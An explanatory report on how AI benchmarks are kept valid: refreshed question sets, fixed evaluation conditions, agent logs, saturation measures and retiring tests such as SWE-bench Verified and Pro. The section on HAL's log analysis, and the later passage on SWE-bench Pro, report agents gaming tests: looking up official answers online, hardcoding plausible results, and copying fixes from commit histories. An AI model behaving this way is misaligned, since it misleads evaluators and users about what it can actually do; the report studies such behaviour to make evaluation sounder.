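When questions are kept private, as FrontierCode's are, outsiders cannot look for faulty ones. The physicists who audited CritPt could find its errors only because they had the questions. A matched public sample only partly makes up for this, because if 10% of the reference answers were wrong in both sets, the public and private scores would still agree.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail containing audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. An operator could publish most of this without releasing the questions, but readers would still have to trust the operator's account or rely on an independent auditor. Keeping questions private also doesn't stop a test from becoming too easy as models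 improve.

### Replacing the questions

An operator can instead publish its questions and replace them before many new models have trained on them. Four projects show how this works and how hard it is to sustain.

LiveBench has 18 tasks in six categories, each task designed to have 40 to 100 questions. White and colleagues take material from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, film synopses, datasets and research abstracts, and often alter it. They reword competition problems and reorder the answers, and they insert typing errors into abstracts for a proofreading task. They planned to replace a sixth of the questions in each monthly update, so that the whole set would turn over about every six months. The newest questions stay unpublished for a month. On this schedule, a typical question is public for about five months, so a model trained during that time could still have seen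 it. The team had released two updates when it described this plan, and it is unclear whether it still follows the plan in late 2026.

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It records when each problem came out, so users can score a model only on those published after its training cutoff. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6* was still ranking models on that version in May 2026, but it is unclear when the maintainers last added problems. That date matters more than the benchmark's reputation for being free of contamination, because a model whose cutoff is later than the newest problem has no safe problems left. The Artificial Analysis index has excluded LiveCodeBench since version 4, in January 2026.

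SWE-rebench was running in mid-2026. Its software searches GitHub for issues that programmers have resolved, sets up each project in a working environment, and validates the tests used to check an agent's fix. The team then filters the tasks for quality, difficulty and reproducibility. The leaderboard marks a result in red if it includes tasks created before the model's release. This rule is cautious because a model's training data usually ends some time before its release.

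SWE-rebench had 57 problems from 46 repositories for February 2026. The team then moved from monthly updates to larger batches, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, which reports 110 new tasks for March, April and part of May. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 Python tasks as of June 25. A further set followed on July 26. *SWE-rebench-07-2026* (Badertdinov, 2026) describes it as 111 hard tasks from the July leaderboard, in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript.

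SWE-bench-Live uses a similar automated process, but its monthly update schedule seems to have lapsed. *SWE-bench Goes Live* describes a first release of 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all from GitHub issues created since 2024. In June 2025 the collection grew to 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories, and the team planned to update it every month. In March 2026 the June 2025 update was still the latest news on the project's website.

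### Why scores change when the questions do

Models often score lower on fresh questions, but contamination may not explain the whole difference. Paper Notes' *SWE-rebench* reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Memorization may account for some of the 18-point gap, but the tasks also come from different projects, and the fresh ones may be harder.

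Later results from SWE-rebench show how much a score can change for reasons other than contamination. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% on the February tasks. Contamination is an unlikely cause, since a model that had memorised tasks would normally do better on the older ones. Between the two months, the maintainers removed an 80-step limit, stopped giving models a demonstration, and started supplying the names of functions that the tests call for some tasks. The published scores don't separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the new tasks.

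Gemini 3 Flash Preview's drop from 57.6% on the December tasks to 52.5% on the February ones could easily be due to chance rather than contamination. With only 57 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a score near 60% a standard error of about six points. The leaderboard's margins are much smaller, such as 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, because they reflect only the variation across five runs on the same tasks. A batch of 110 tasks reduces the standard error to between four and five points.

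The LiveBench team prefers to replace the easiest tasks as well as the oldest, so a model's score can fall after an update even if the model had not been trained on any of the old questions.

The remedy, described earlier, is to keep the method fixed and run some older models on every new batch as controls. If scores fall as much for the older models as for the newer ones, the questions have probably become harder. This costs money, because each batch needs new runs of models that few people still use. The SWE-rebench team stopped testing 13 models in January 2026 alone, including GPT-4.1 and o3, and so lost some of the controls that could separate contamination from difficulty.

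## Running every model under the same conditions

Two organisations can run the same questions and get scores that aren't comparable. Surge AI created the GDP.pdf benchmark, and Artificial Analysis runs the same 100 tasks for its index. Surge AI sends each PDF to the model developer's own document feature and grades the answers with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself, adds page images for models that accept them, and grades with GPT-5.6 Luna. If a model scores higher in one version, the cause could be the document software, the grader or chance.

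### What has to stay fixed

The table lists conditions that can change a score, with settings that Artificial Analysis publishes for version 5.0.1 of its index.

| Condition | Artificial Analysis' setting | How it can change a score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions without worked examples | An example shows the model what kind of answer will pass |
| Scaffold | mini-swe-agent for Terminal-Bench 4.0; the company's own Stirrup for AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode 2.0 | It controls what the model sees and remembers between steps |
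| Tools | Code execution without internet access for AA-Briefcase; none for HLE-Diamond | A model with web search may find the answer online |
| Limits | 50 turns for AutomationBench-AA, 500 steps for Terminal-Bench 4.0, 1,000 for Terminal-Bench-Science | A slow but capable agent may run out of steps |
| Reasoning effort | Named with the model, as in "GPT-5.5 (medium)" | More reasoning often helps on hard tasks |
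| Attempts | One for HLE-Diamond, three for Terminal-Bench 4.0, five for CritPt v2 | More attempts reduce the effect of luck |
| Grader model | GPT-5.6 Luna for HLE-Diamond; GPT-6 Luna for FrontierCode 2.0 | One grader may be stricter than another |
| API provider | Up to 30 retries when a request fails | Errors can count as wrong answers |

The harness sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model through their own APIs, at different speeds. Speed matters in FrontierCode 2.0 because each attempt has a time limit, and the harness grades whatever the agent has finished when time runs out. The same model could therefore score lower through a slow provider than through a fast one.

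A model's score depends as much on how the operator counts repeated attempts as on how many it runs. If a model has a 40% chance of passing a task on each attempt, its expected score is 40% when the operator averages three attempts. It rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³) when the operator counts the task as passed if any of the three succeeds. Artificial Analysis generally averages the attempts.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, for about ten times the cost per task. If a leaderboard entry gives only the model's name, its score could come from either setting.

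A fair comparison can use different settings for different models. Artificial Analysis limits models without reasoning to 16,384 output tokens (pieces of text), but gives reasoning models as many as their developers allow. A single low limit would cut off the models that reason longest. Artificial Analysis also uses the developer's recommended temperature, if there is one, to set how random a model's word choices are. Models can still receive different inputs. Of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 include images, and a model that can't take images receives only the text but is still graded on all 1,000. Its lower score is a fair measure of what it can do, but not of how well it reasons.

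### The HAL study

Before 2025, outsiders could rarely find test results for two agents under the same conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) covers nine models and nine agent benchmarks in web navigation, software engineering, scientific research and customer service. The paper found that earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. The team behind the leaderboard, HAL, which is based at Princeton University, carried out 21,730 runs at a total cost of about $40,000.

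The HAL harness works in four steps:

1. The scaffold's developer wraps it in a single Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. Any scaffold with such a function can run on any of the benchmarks the harness supports.
2. The harness starts the agent in an environment of its own, separate from the benchmark's software. Old benchmarks often need old software packages, and the separation prevents them from clashing with the agent's.
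3. One software library translates the agent's requests into the form that each model's API expects, while another logs every request and response, with the tokens used and the cost.
4. The benchmark's scoring code grades the answers, and the harness sends the results to the leaderboard.

The harness can spread the runs over hundreds of rented virtual machines, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours.

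The team compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract overstates this by saying that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, because the 21 cases include ties. The test was also narrow. It used four models from 2025, and for Anthropic's three, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens. The result shows that an operator can't assume the highest setting gives a model's best score, but it doesn't contradict the large gain that Claude Opus 5.5 gets from maximum effort.

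The choice of scaffold greatly affected both cost and accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, the whole test cost $171 for GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using only one scaffold would have favoured one developer. A general-purpose scaffold wasn't neutral either, as it scored below the specialised scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

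### What the logs revealed

A score doesn't show how an agent reached its answer. Kapoor and colleagues therefore searched agent logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find behaviour that researchers describe. They checked a sample of its findings by hand. The main analysis covered 1,634 logs from three benchmarks.

In eight cases, agents on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, found the official answer online. They located the benchmark's data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, or its paper on a preprint server. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Agents also met obstacles, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Not all of these obstacles caused the failure, since agents often recover from errors, but a harness that crashes browsers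 lowers scores for reasons unrelated to the model.

Agents running AssistantBench also received conflicting instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return nothing if they couldn't find an answer, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the scoring code counted these explanations as wrong answers.

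The most serious problem the team found was in TAU-bench Airline, which tests customer service agents. The scaffold in the benchmark's official repository included actual test tasks among the examples it gave the model to follow. The team found this only after paying for the runs, and had to exclude that scaffold's results. The logs also show behavior that the scores don't measure. For example, an agent that books a flight with the wrong credit card gets a zero, the same as one that gives up without spending anything.

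### How Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95.5%

One of HAL's benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, gives an agent the code and data from a published paper. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. HAL's standard scaffold for the benchmark was CORE-Agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with it.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the HAL team that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. The team checked this and published the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025. Four models have scores with both scaffolds:

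| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first with one scaffold and last with the other. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain represents 16 more of the benchmark's 45 tasks, far more than luck would explain. The model still scored 42% with CORE-Agent when its reasoning effort was set to high, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)*.

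The HAL team wasn't sure why Claude Code helped the newer models so much. Anthropic may have trained them to work well with it, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have guided weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

The rest of the increase came from grading. To write the answer key, the benchmark's creators ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the three results. For some papers all three results were identical, so the range was a single value and a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. Other tasks had instructions that could reasonably be read in more than one way. The team reviewed the responses by hand and marked Opus 4.5 correct on eight affected tasks. It also removed a task whose dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95.5%, with two failures left.

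As with Terminal-Bench 2.0, many of these faults became apparent only with stronger agents. The best agent scored about 20% when the benchmark was new. The team regraded only Opus 4.5's responses, so Princeton University's *HAL* page lists its regraded score of 95.5% beside an automatic score of 62.2% for Sonnet 4.5. Part of that gap may come from the regrading, and Opus 4.5's automatic score of 77.8% is the fairer comparison. The page now carries a notice that the team has paused adding new models.

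### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a larger public benchmark for the same problem. The agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need.

The official ARC-AGI-3 setup at first discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out each game afresh on every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a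 sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize responded by reporting two scores. Its standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its provider adapter uses the features that each developer built for managing long tasks, such as saved reasoning and compaction. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two setups gave these results for one model:

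| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the standard setup and by about three points with the adapter. The highest effort also cost the least on both setups. ARC Prize's policy is one run per result, so the small differences in the adapter column could be due to chance.

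In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Changing the setup also reverses the order of the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% on that setup and 97.5% with the adapter.

The two kinds of score are easy to confuse because ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without naming the setup. It gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, which comes from the standard setup, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, which comes from the adapter. On the standard setup alone, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

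### A common setup or each model's best

ARC Prize says that only a common setup allows a direct comparison between developers, and it expects a truly general AI to solve the games under those conditions. The people who write a special setup can also do much of the work of solving a game themselves, as happened in a test with Duke University reported by The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that its hand-made scaffold was designed for, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Artificial Analysis avoids developers' document features in GDP.pdf because users can't see how these features work, and because they vary with the company hosting the model.

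OpenAI counters that its models are trained to keep their reasoning and that people who use them in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, get that feature, so a test that removes it doesn't measure the product those people use. A common setup also isn't necessarily neutral, as HAL's results with SeeAct and Browser-Use showed. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked newer features.

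The Duke result is weaker evidence against the provider adapter than it may seem, because a scaffold written for one game includes knowledge of that game, while saved reasoning and compaction work on any long task. It therefore makes sense to forbid scaffolds built for particular test tasks but allow general features that every customer can use.

The more useful score depends on the decision. A company choosing a coding agent will use the model with its developer's scaffold, so it should look at scores for that combination. A researcher comparing a new model with an old one needs a setup that stays the same. Artificial Analysis uses common scaffolds for its agent tests, so its index may understate what some current models achieve in their developers' own products if the CORE-Bench pattern holds for them. Reporting both scores, as ARC Prize does, serves both the company and the researcher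 but requires two sets of runs.

### Why conditions change when the tasks don't

An operator who fixes every setting can still get different results a year later, because other companies control much of the equipment, including the models that grade answers. When developers withdraw old models from their APIs, nobody can use them to score new answers. AA-Briefcase divides its rubric checks among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Artificial Analysis uses the same grader for a given check on every tested model. If Google withdrew Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, about a third of the checks would need a new grader.

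An operator can prepare for a change of grader by running the old and new graders on the same stored answers while both are available. Suppose the old grader passes 600 of 1,000 answers and the new one passes 620. A model tested after the switch would gain about two points from the change of grader alone. The difference of 20 could also hide 80 disagreements, if the new grader passes 50 answers that the old one failed and fails 30 that the old one passed. Some models may then gain much more than others. Regrading all the stored answers with the new grader restores a common standard. If an open-weight model grades well enough, the operator can avoid the problem by using it as the grader and keeping a copy.

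The tested models and their APIs can change too. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name, without notice. Services that pass requests on to several hosts may also use different quantizations, which are compressed copies of a model that need less memory and can be less accurate. Several of HAL's scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed one option from the API for its o3 and o4-mini models.

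Software packages also change over time, so evaluators usually record the exact version of each one. For its version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis publishes the versions of hundreds of packages in the agent's environment. Recording versions doesn't help with live websites, which may add checks to block automated visitors and make the same task harder.

An operator can detect these changes by periodically rerunning a control model, ideally an open-weight one on its own computers. Suppose the control passes 120 of 200 tasks in January and 104 in July. This drop of eight percentage points could be chance, since the difference between two independent runs of 200 tasks has a standard error of up to about five points. But if the July logs show that 12 of the newly failed tasks stopped at the same broken download, the operator has found the cause. To detect changes in an outside API, the operator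 also has to rerun a model through that API, because a control on its own computers doesn't use it.

### Logs and shared formats

Outsiders can check a score only if the operator publishes more than the final percentage. HAL publishes its logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of requests and responses from the original study. A reader can open a failed run and judge whether the agent, the scaffold or the grader was at fault. The team encrypts the files so that programs collecting text for training don't pick up the tasks, but anyone can download the script that decrypts them. ARC Prize publishes replays that show each action a model took in a game. An operator with a private test set can't publish full logs without revealing the questions.

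Logs from different platforms are hard to compare if each uses its own names and file layout. A shared result format, such as the one from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, puts the same information in the same place in every record. This helps when one model has several scores on the same benchmark. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists two scores for the model on CORE-Bench Hard, 42.2% with CORE-Agent and 33.3% with a general-purpose scaffold. The model has two more with Claude Code, 77.8% and 95.5%. In a database that stored only the model, the benchmark and the percentage, these four results would seem to contradict each other. Fields for the scaffold and the grading method would show that the results come from different tests and let a program select the ones that match.

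Good labels also help readers spot results that aren't directly comparable. A coding leaderboard from the data company Snorkel AI lists the scaffold, its version and the effort level for every entry. GPT-6 Astra passes 16.3% of checkpoints on the strictest measure at extra high effort and 14.8% at medium effort, a difference of three checkpoints out of 196. The two entries used different versions of Codex, 0.153.3 and 0.159.2, so Snorkel AI would have to run both settings on the same version to isolate the effect of effort.

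## Deciding when a test should be retired

A test can stop being informative even when consistent conditions keep its scores comparable. Operators retire tests for four main reasons, each with a different remedy.

| Reason | How an operator notices | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models score almost the same, close to the highest possible score | Add harder tasks or move to another test |
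| Contamination | Models can recite tasks or answers | Replace the tasks with new or private ones |
| Wrong answers or faulty graders | Experts find correct work that fails, or bad work that passes | Repair or remove the faulty tasks |
| Obsolete task | Nobody needs the skill any more | Drop the test |

The reasons for retiring a test are easy to confuse. Faulty tasks can keep scores low, as they did on CritPt, and contamination can raise scores to the maximum before models have the skill being tested. An operator who looks only at the scores may therefore write harder tasks when the old ones need repair.

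Stanford University (2025) warns that such mistakes may lead developers who trust the faulty scores to fund weaker models or hold back good ones. The Stanford researchers Sanmi Koyejo and Truong hope to work with benchmarking organisations to correct or remove flawed benchmarks.

### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a formula for saturation. Under its definition, a benchmark is saturated when the scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are near the highest level observed. If the scores are close together but far below that level, the benchmark is "stagnated", and better models may spread the scores out again. Reaching human level doesn't count as saturation, because models can still differ above it.

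The calculation uses only the number of tasks and the leaderboard scores:

1. Take the best score, s1, and the fifth-best, s5, as fractions.
2. Replace the number of tasks, n, with a smaller "effective size", n_eff = n^0.5.
3. Estimate the standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / n_eff].
4. Divide the gap by this error: R = (s1 − s5) / SE.
5. Compute the index: exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. In the study, values below 0.01 are very low, those from 0.01 up to 0.3 are low, those from 0.3 up to 0.7 are moderate, those from 0.7 up to 0.9 are high, and those of 0.9 or more are very high.

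Suppose the best model scores 0.92 on a test of 400 tasks and the fifth-best scores 0.88. The effective size is √400 = 20, so SE = √(0.1792 / 20) = 0.095. The gap of 0.04 gives R = 0.42 and a high index of 0.84. If the formula uses all 400 tasks instead, SE falls to 0.021, R rises to 1.89 and the index drops to a low 0.03, which reverses the conclusion.

The team chose the square root of the number of tasks because its benchmarks ranged from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny errors and looked unsaturated. As a result, SE no longer measures the actual uncertainty of the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the top five models were 11.4 points apart. The formula uses 50, the square root of 2,500, as the number of questions and gives R = 1.23. With all 2,500, the gap would be almost nine standard errors.

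The study also has a separate check, which treats the top models as statistically similar if R is at most 1.96. This check and the index can give conflicting results. Humanity's Last Exam has a low index, 0.22, yet its top models count as similar. The models in the invented example are also similar by this check, even when all 400 tasks count and the index is 0.03.

### What a retirement rule needs

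Suppose an operator retires any test whose index reaches 0.7. If a test has 400 tasks and scores are around 90%, an operator using the study's effective size would retire it once the top five models were within about 5.7 points of each other. An operator using the full 400 tasks would keep it until they were within about 1.3 points. Which tests are retired would therefore depend largely on the exponent used to calculate effective size.

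The team's own sensitivity analysis also found that most benchmarks changed bands when the index was calculated differently. Only 18.3% (11 of 60) stayed in the same band when the team used the full number of tasks, 23.3% when it set every test's effective size to 1, and 48.3% when it compared the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The index is therefore better for deciding which tests to review first than for triggering retirement automatically.

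The index also doesn't measure how close the top scores are to the maximum. LiveBench had an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79%, which the study interprets as stagnation rather than completion. If the best model on a 400-task test scored 12% and the fifth-best 10%, the index would be 0.96, even though every model would have failed at least 88% of the tasks.

An operator can improve on the formula by using the results for each task. Suppose the model that scores 92% passes 24 tasks that the 88% model fails, and fails eight that it passes. The difference is still 16 tasks, or four points, but its standard error is now about 1.4 points instead of 2.1, because tasks where both models got the same result no longer add noise. The gap is almost three standard errors, so this test still separates the two models.

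A sensible rule would be to start a review when such paired comparisons can't separate the leading models for two or three rounds of new releases in a row. Experts would then read the remaining failures to find out how many of the tasks are solvable. If the models pass nearly all the solvable ones, the test is saturated at the frontier. If not, the operator may only need to add tasks, run more attempts or wait.

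### Six hypotheses about why tests saturate

The study applied its index to 60 text benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. Most of the candidates came from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and 23 researchers recorded the benchmarks' properties. The study found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, 14 of them very high. Using the full number of tasks would lower the index of every benchmark on which the top models differ at all, so the finding that nearly half are saturated depends on the number of tasks used in the calculation.

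The team then tested six hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more often saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic or mixed ones | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-curated tests did better at similar ages, but the groups' ages differed widely |
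| Closed formats, such as multiple choice, saturate faster than open answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60 | Saturation rose with age, but not significantly; popularity had no significant link once the team controlled for age |
| Tests with varied wording last longer than those built from templates | 46 varied, 14 templated | No significant difference |

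The result on private tests is too weak to guide an operator because it covers only four of them. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so four private ones would all escape saturation about 7% of the time by luck alone. Even that outcome would have been unconvincing evidence that secrecy helps, so the finding can't show that secrecy has no effect on how long a test lasts.

The study's strongest predictors were age and the number of tasks. Age has a modest effect in the simple comparison, where 42.9% of benchmarks up to two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The effect of the number of tasks is harder to interpret because that number is part of the index. If the invented test had 10,000 tasks instead of 400, with the same scores of 0.92 and 0.88, its index would fall from 0.84 to 0.41. A larger test does measure small differences more precisely,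 but that follows from statistics and can be shown without a survey of benchmarks. It is also unsurprising that the study's regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, since test size was one of its predictors.

Expert curation has better support, though its effect is also hard to separate from that of age. Crowdsourced tests were older on average and more often saturated, while the synthetic ones were too new to judge. Expert-curated tests were less saturated at comparable ages, and the study cites ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that had resisted saturation despite long exposure. Such resistance can end quickly; GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version, with one of its two setups. An operator has good reasons to pay experts, including fewer faulty tasks, but the study doesn't establish how much longer their tests last.

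Saturation can also be a good sign. A valid test has served its purpose if models pass it because they have mastered the skill. The test is inadequate if scores converge only because it is too small or too narrow to reveal differences that matter to users.

### A procedure for retirement

Once an operator has a reason to retire a test, it still has to decide how much to retire and whom to tell. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose a procedure and seven criteria. Saturation and contamination are two of these. The others are:

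- **Statistical bias.** If most cases in a test of anomaly detection are normal, a model can score well by calling everything normal.
- **Many annotation errors.** An earlier study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed in MMLU, and an error rate of 6.49% across MMLU as a whole.
- **Task obsolescence.** One broad benchmark gives making words from a bag of letters the same weight as causal reasoning.
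- **Invalidated assumptions.** A popular test hides one fact in a long text and asks the model to find it, while real applications often require a model to find several facts and reason about them.
- **Semantic drift.** The meaning of a label or a question changes as language and social conventions do.

The criteria for retiring a test have no numerical thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues compare them to case law, in which precedent and experience gradually settle what counts. This leaves room for judgement, but two operators could apply the same criteria to the same test and disagree.

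Retirement can be full or partial. Partial retirement keeps the sound parts of a test and corrects or removes the rest. It suits tests with contamination, bias or a few wrong labels. A test with an obsolete task or a false assumption usually needs full retirement, because better labels can't make it relevant.

The procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, the operator regularly checks scores, published criticism and users' complaints against the criteria, and decides how much of the test is still valid. In the reporting phase, the operator publishes its reasons and evidence, the version affected, a timetable, any replacement, and advice on how to read past scores. It should also state in the report that people may keep using the test for purposes such as research. In the notification phase, the operator announces the decision where it first published the test, clearly marks the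 old version in catalogues, and contacts users whose evaluations depend on it.

Benchmark creators know their tests best, but they may have moved on to other work or may want to protect their reputations. AI companies have little reason to abandon a test on which their models do well. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore also let governments, industry bodies and public-interest groups retire a test. A creator who disagreed could appeal to a named contact by a set deadline, and could propose partial retirement instead. A review board would include independent experts.

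Their most detailed proposal concerns the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The office would review common benchmarks for safety-critical capabilities, such as those related to biological weapons, and keep lists of those it had fully or partly retired. It would notify national authorities, and companies with models on the EU market would have to update their documentation by a deadline.

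Such lists could stop a developer from citing an outdated test as evidence of safety. But if a test of a dangerous capability is saturated, models may have acquired that capability, and this warning should stay on record after the test is removed. The proposal offers a design and two partly fictional case studies based on SWE-bench, which don't show that the procedure works.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

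SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests then grade its changes. Before the benchmark's release, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to filter out the faulty ones.

By February 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

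- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra work. One fix in the original project had resolved three issues, and the benchmark's description covers only one of them.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

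The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share may be higher because this audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini did so when given little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly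 reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and it stopped reporting scores.

Later scores complicate the argument from faulty tasks. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. A model that scores 95.5% must have passed at least 59 of the 82. It may remember the fixes, or it may guess what the hidden tests require from the surrounding code. Some of the tasks may also be less faulty than the auditors thought. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

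The plateau was temporary. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 6.9 points, about four standard errors on 500 tasks, so the benchmark could still separate some strong models four months after OpenAI dropped it. Saturation would therefore have been a poor reason to retire it in February. Contamination and faulty tests were better reasons, because they make it unclear what such a lead means.

The tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed patches by models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and would have rejected many that passed the tests. The review covered only 95 of the 500 issues, but it revealed a problem that an audit of failed tasks can't.

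### The replacement and the remaining users

The public part of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's recommended replacement, has 731 tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination there. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track the benchmark.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is compatible with OpenAI's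 estimate, which also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

An operator should audit a replacement as thoroughly as the test it replaces. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination before recommending it, but did not audit the tasks until afterward.

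In both decisions, OpenAI also left out parts of the procedure that San Joaquin and colleagues recommend. It gave reasons and, the first time, named an alternative, but as Ganhotra notes, it didn't publish its verdict on each task either time. Other platforms therefore couldn't carry out a partial retirement by removing the tasks OpenAI had judged faulty and calculating a score for the rest.

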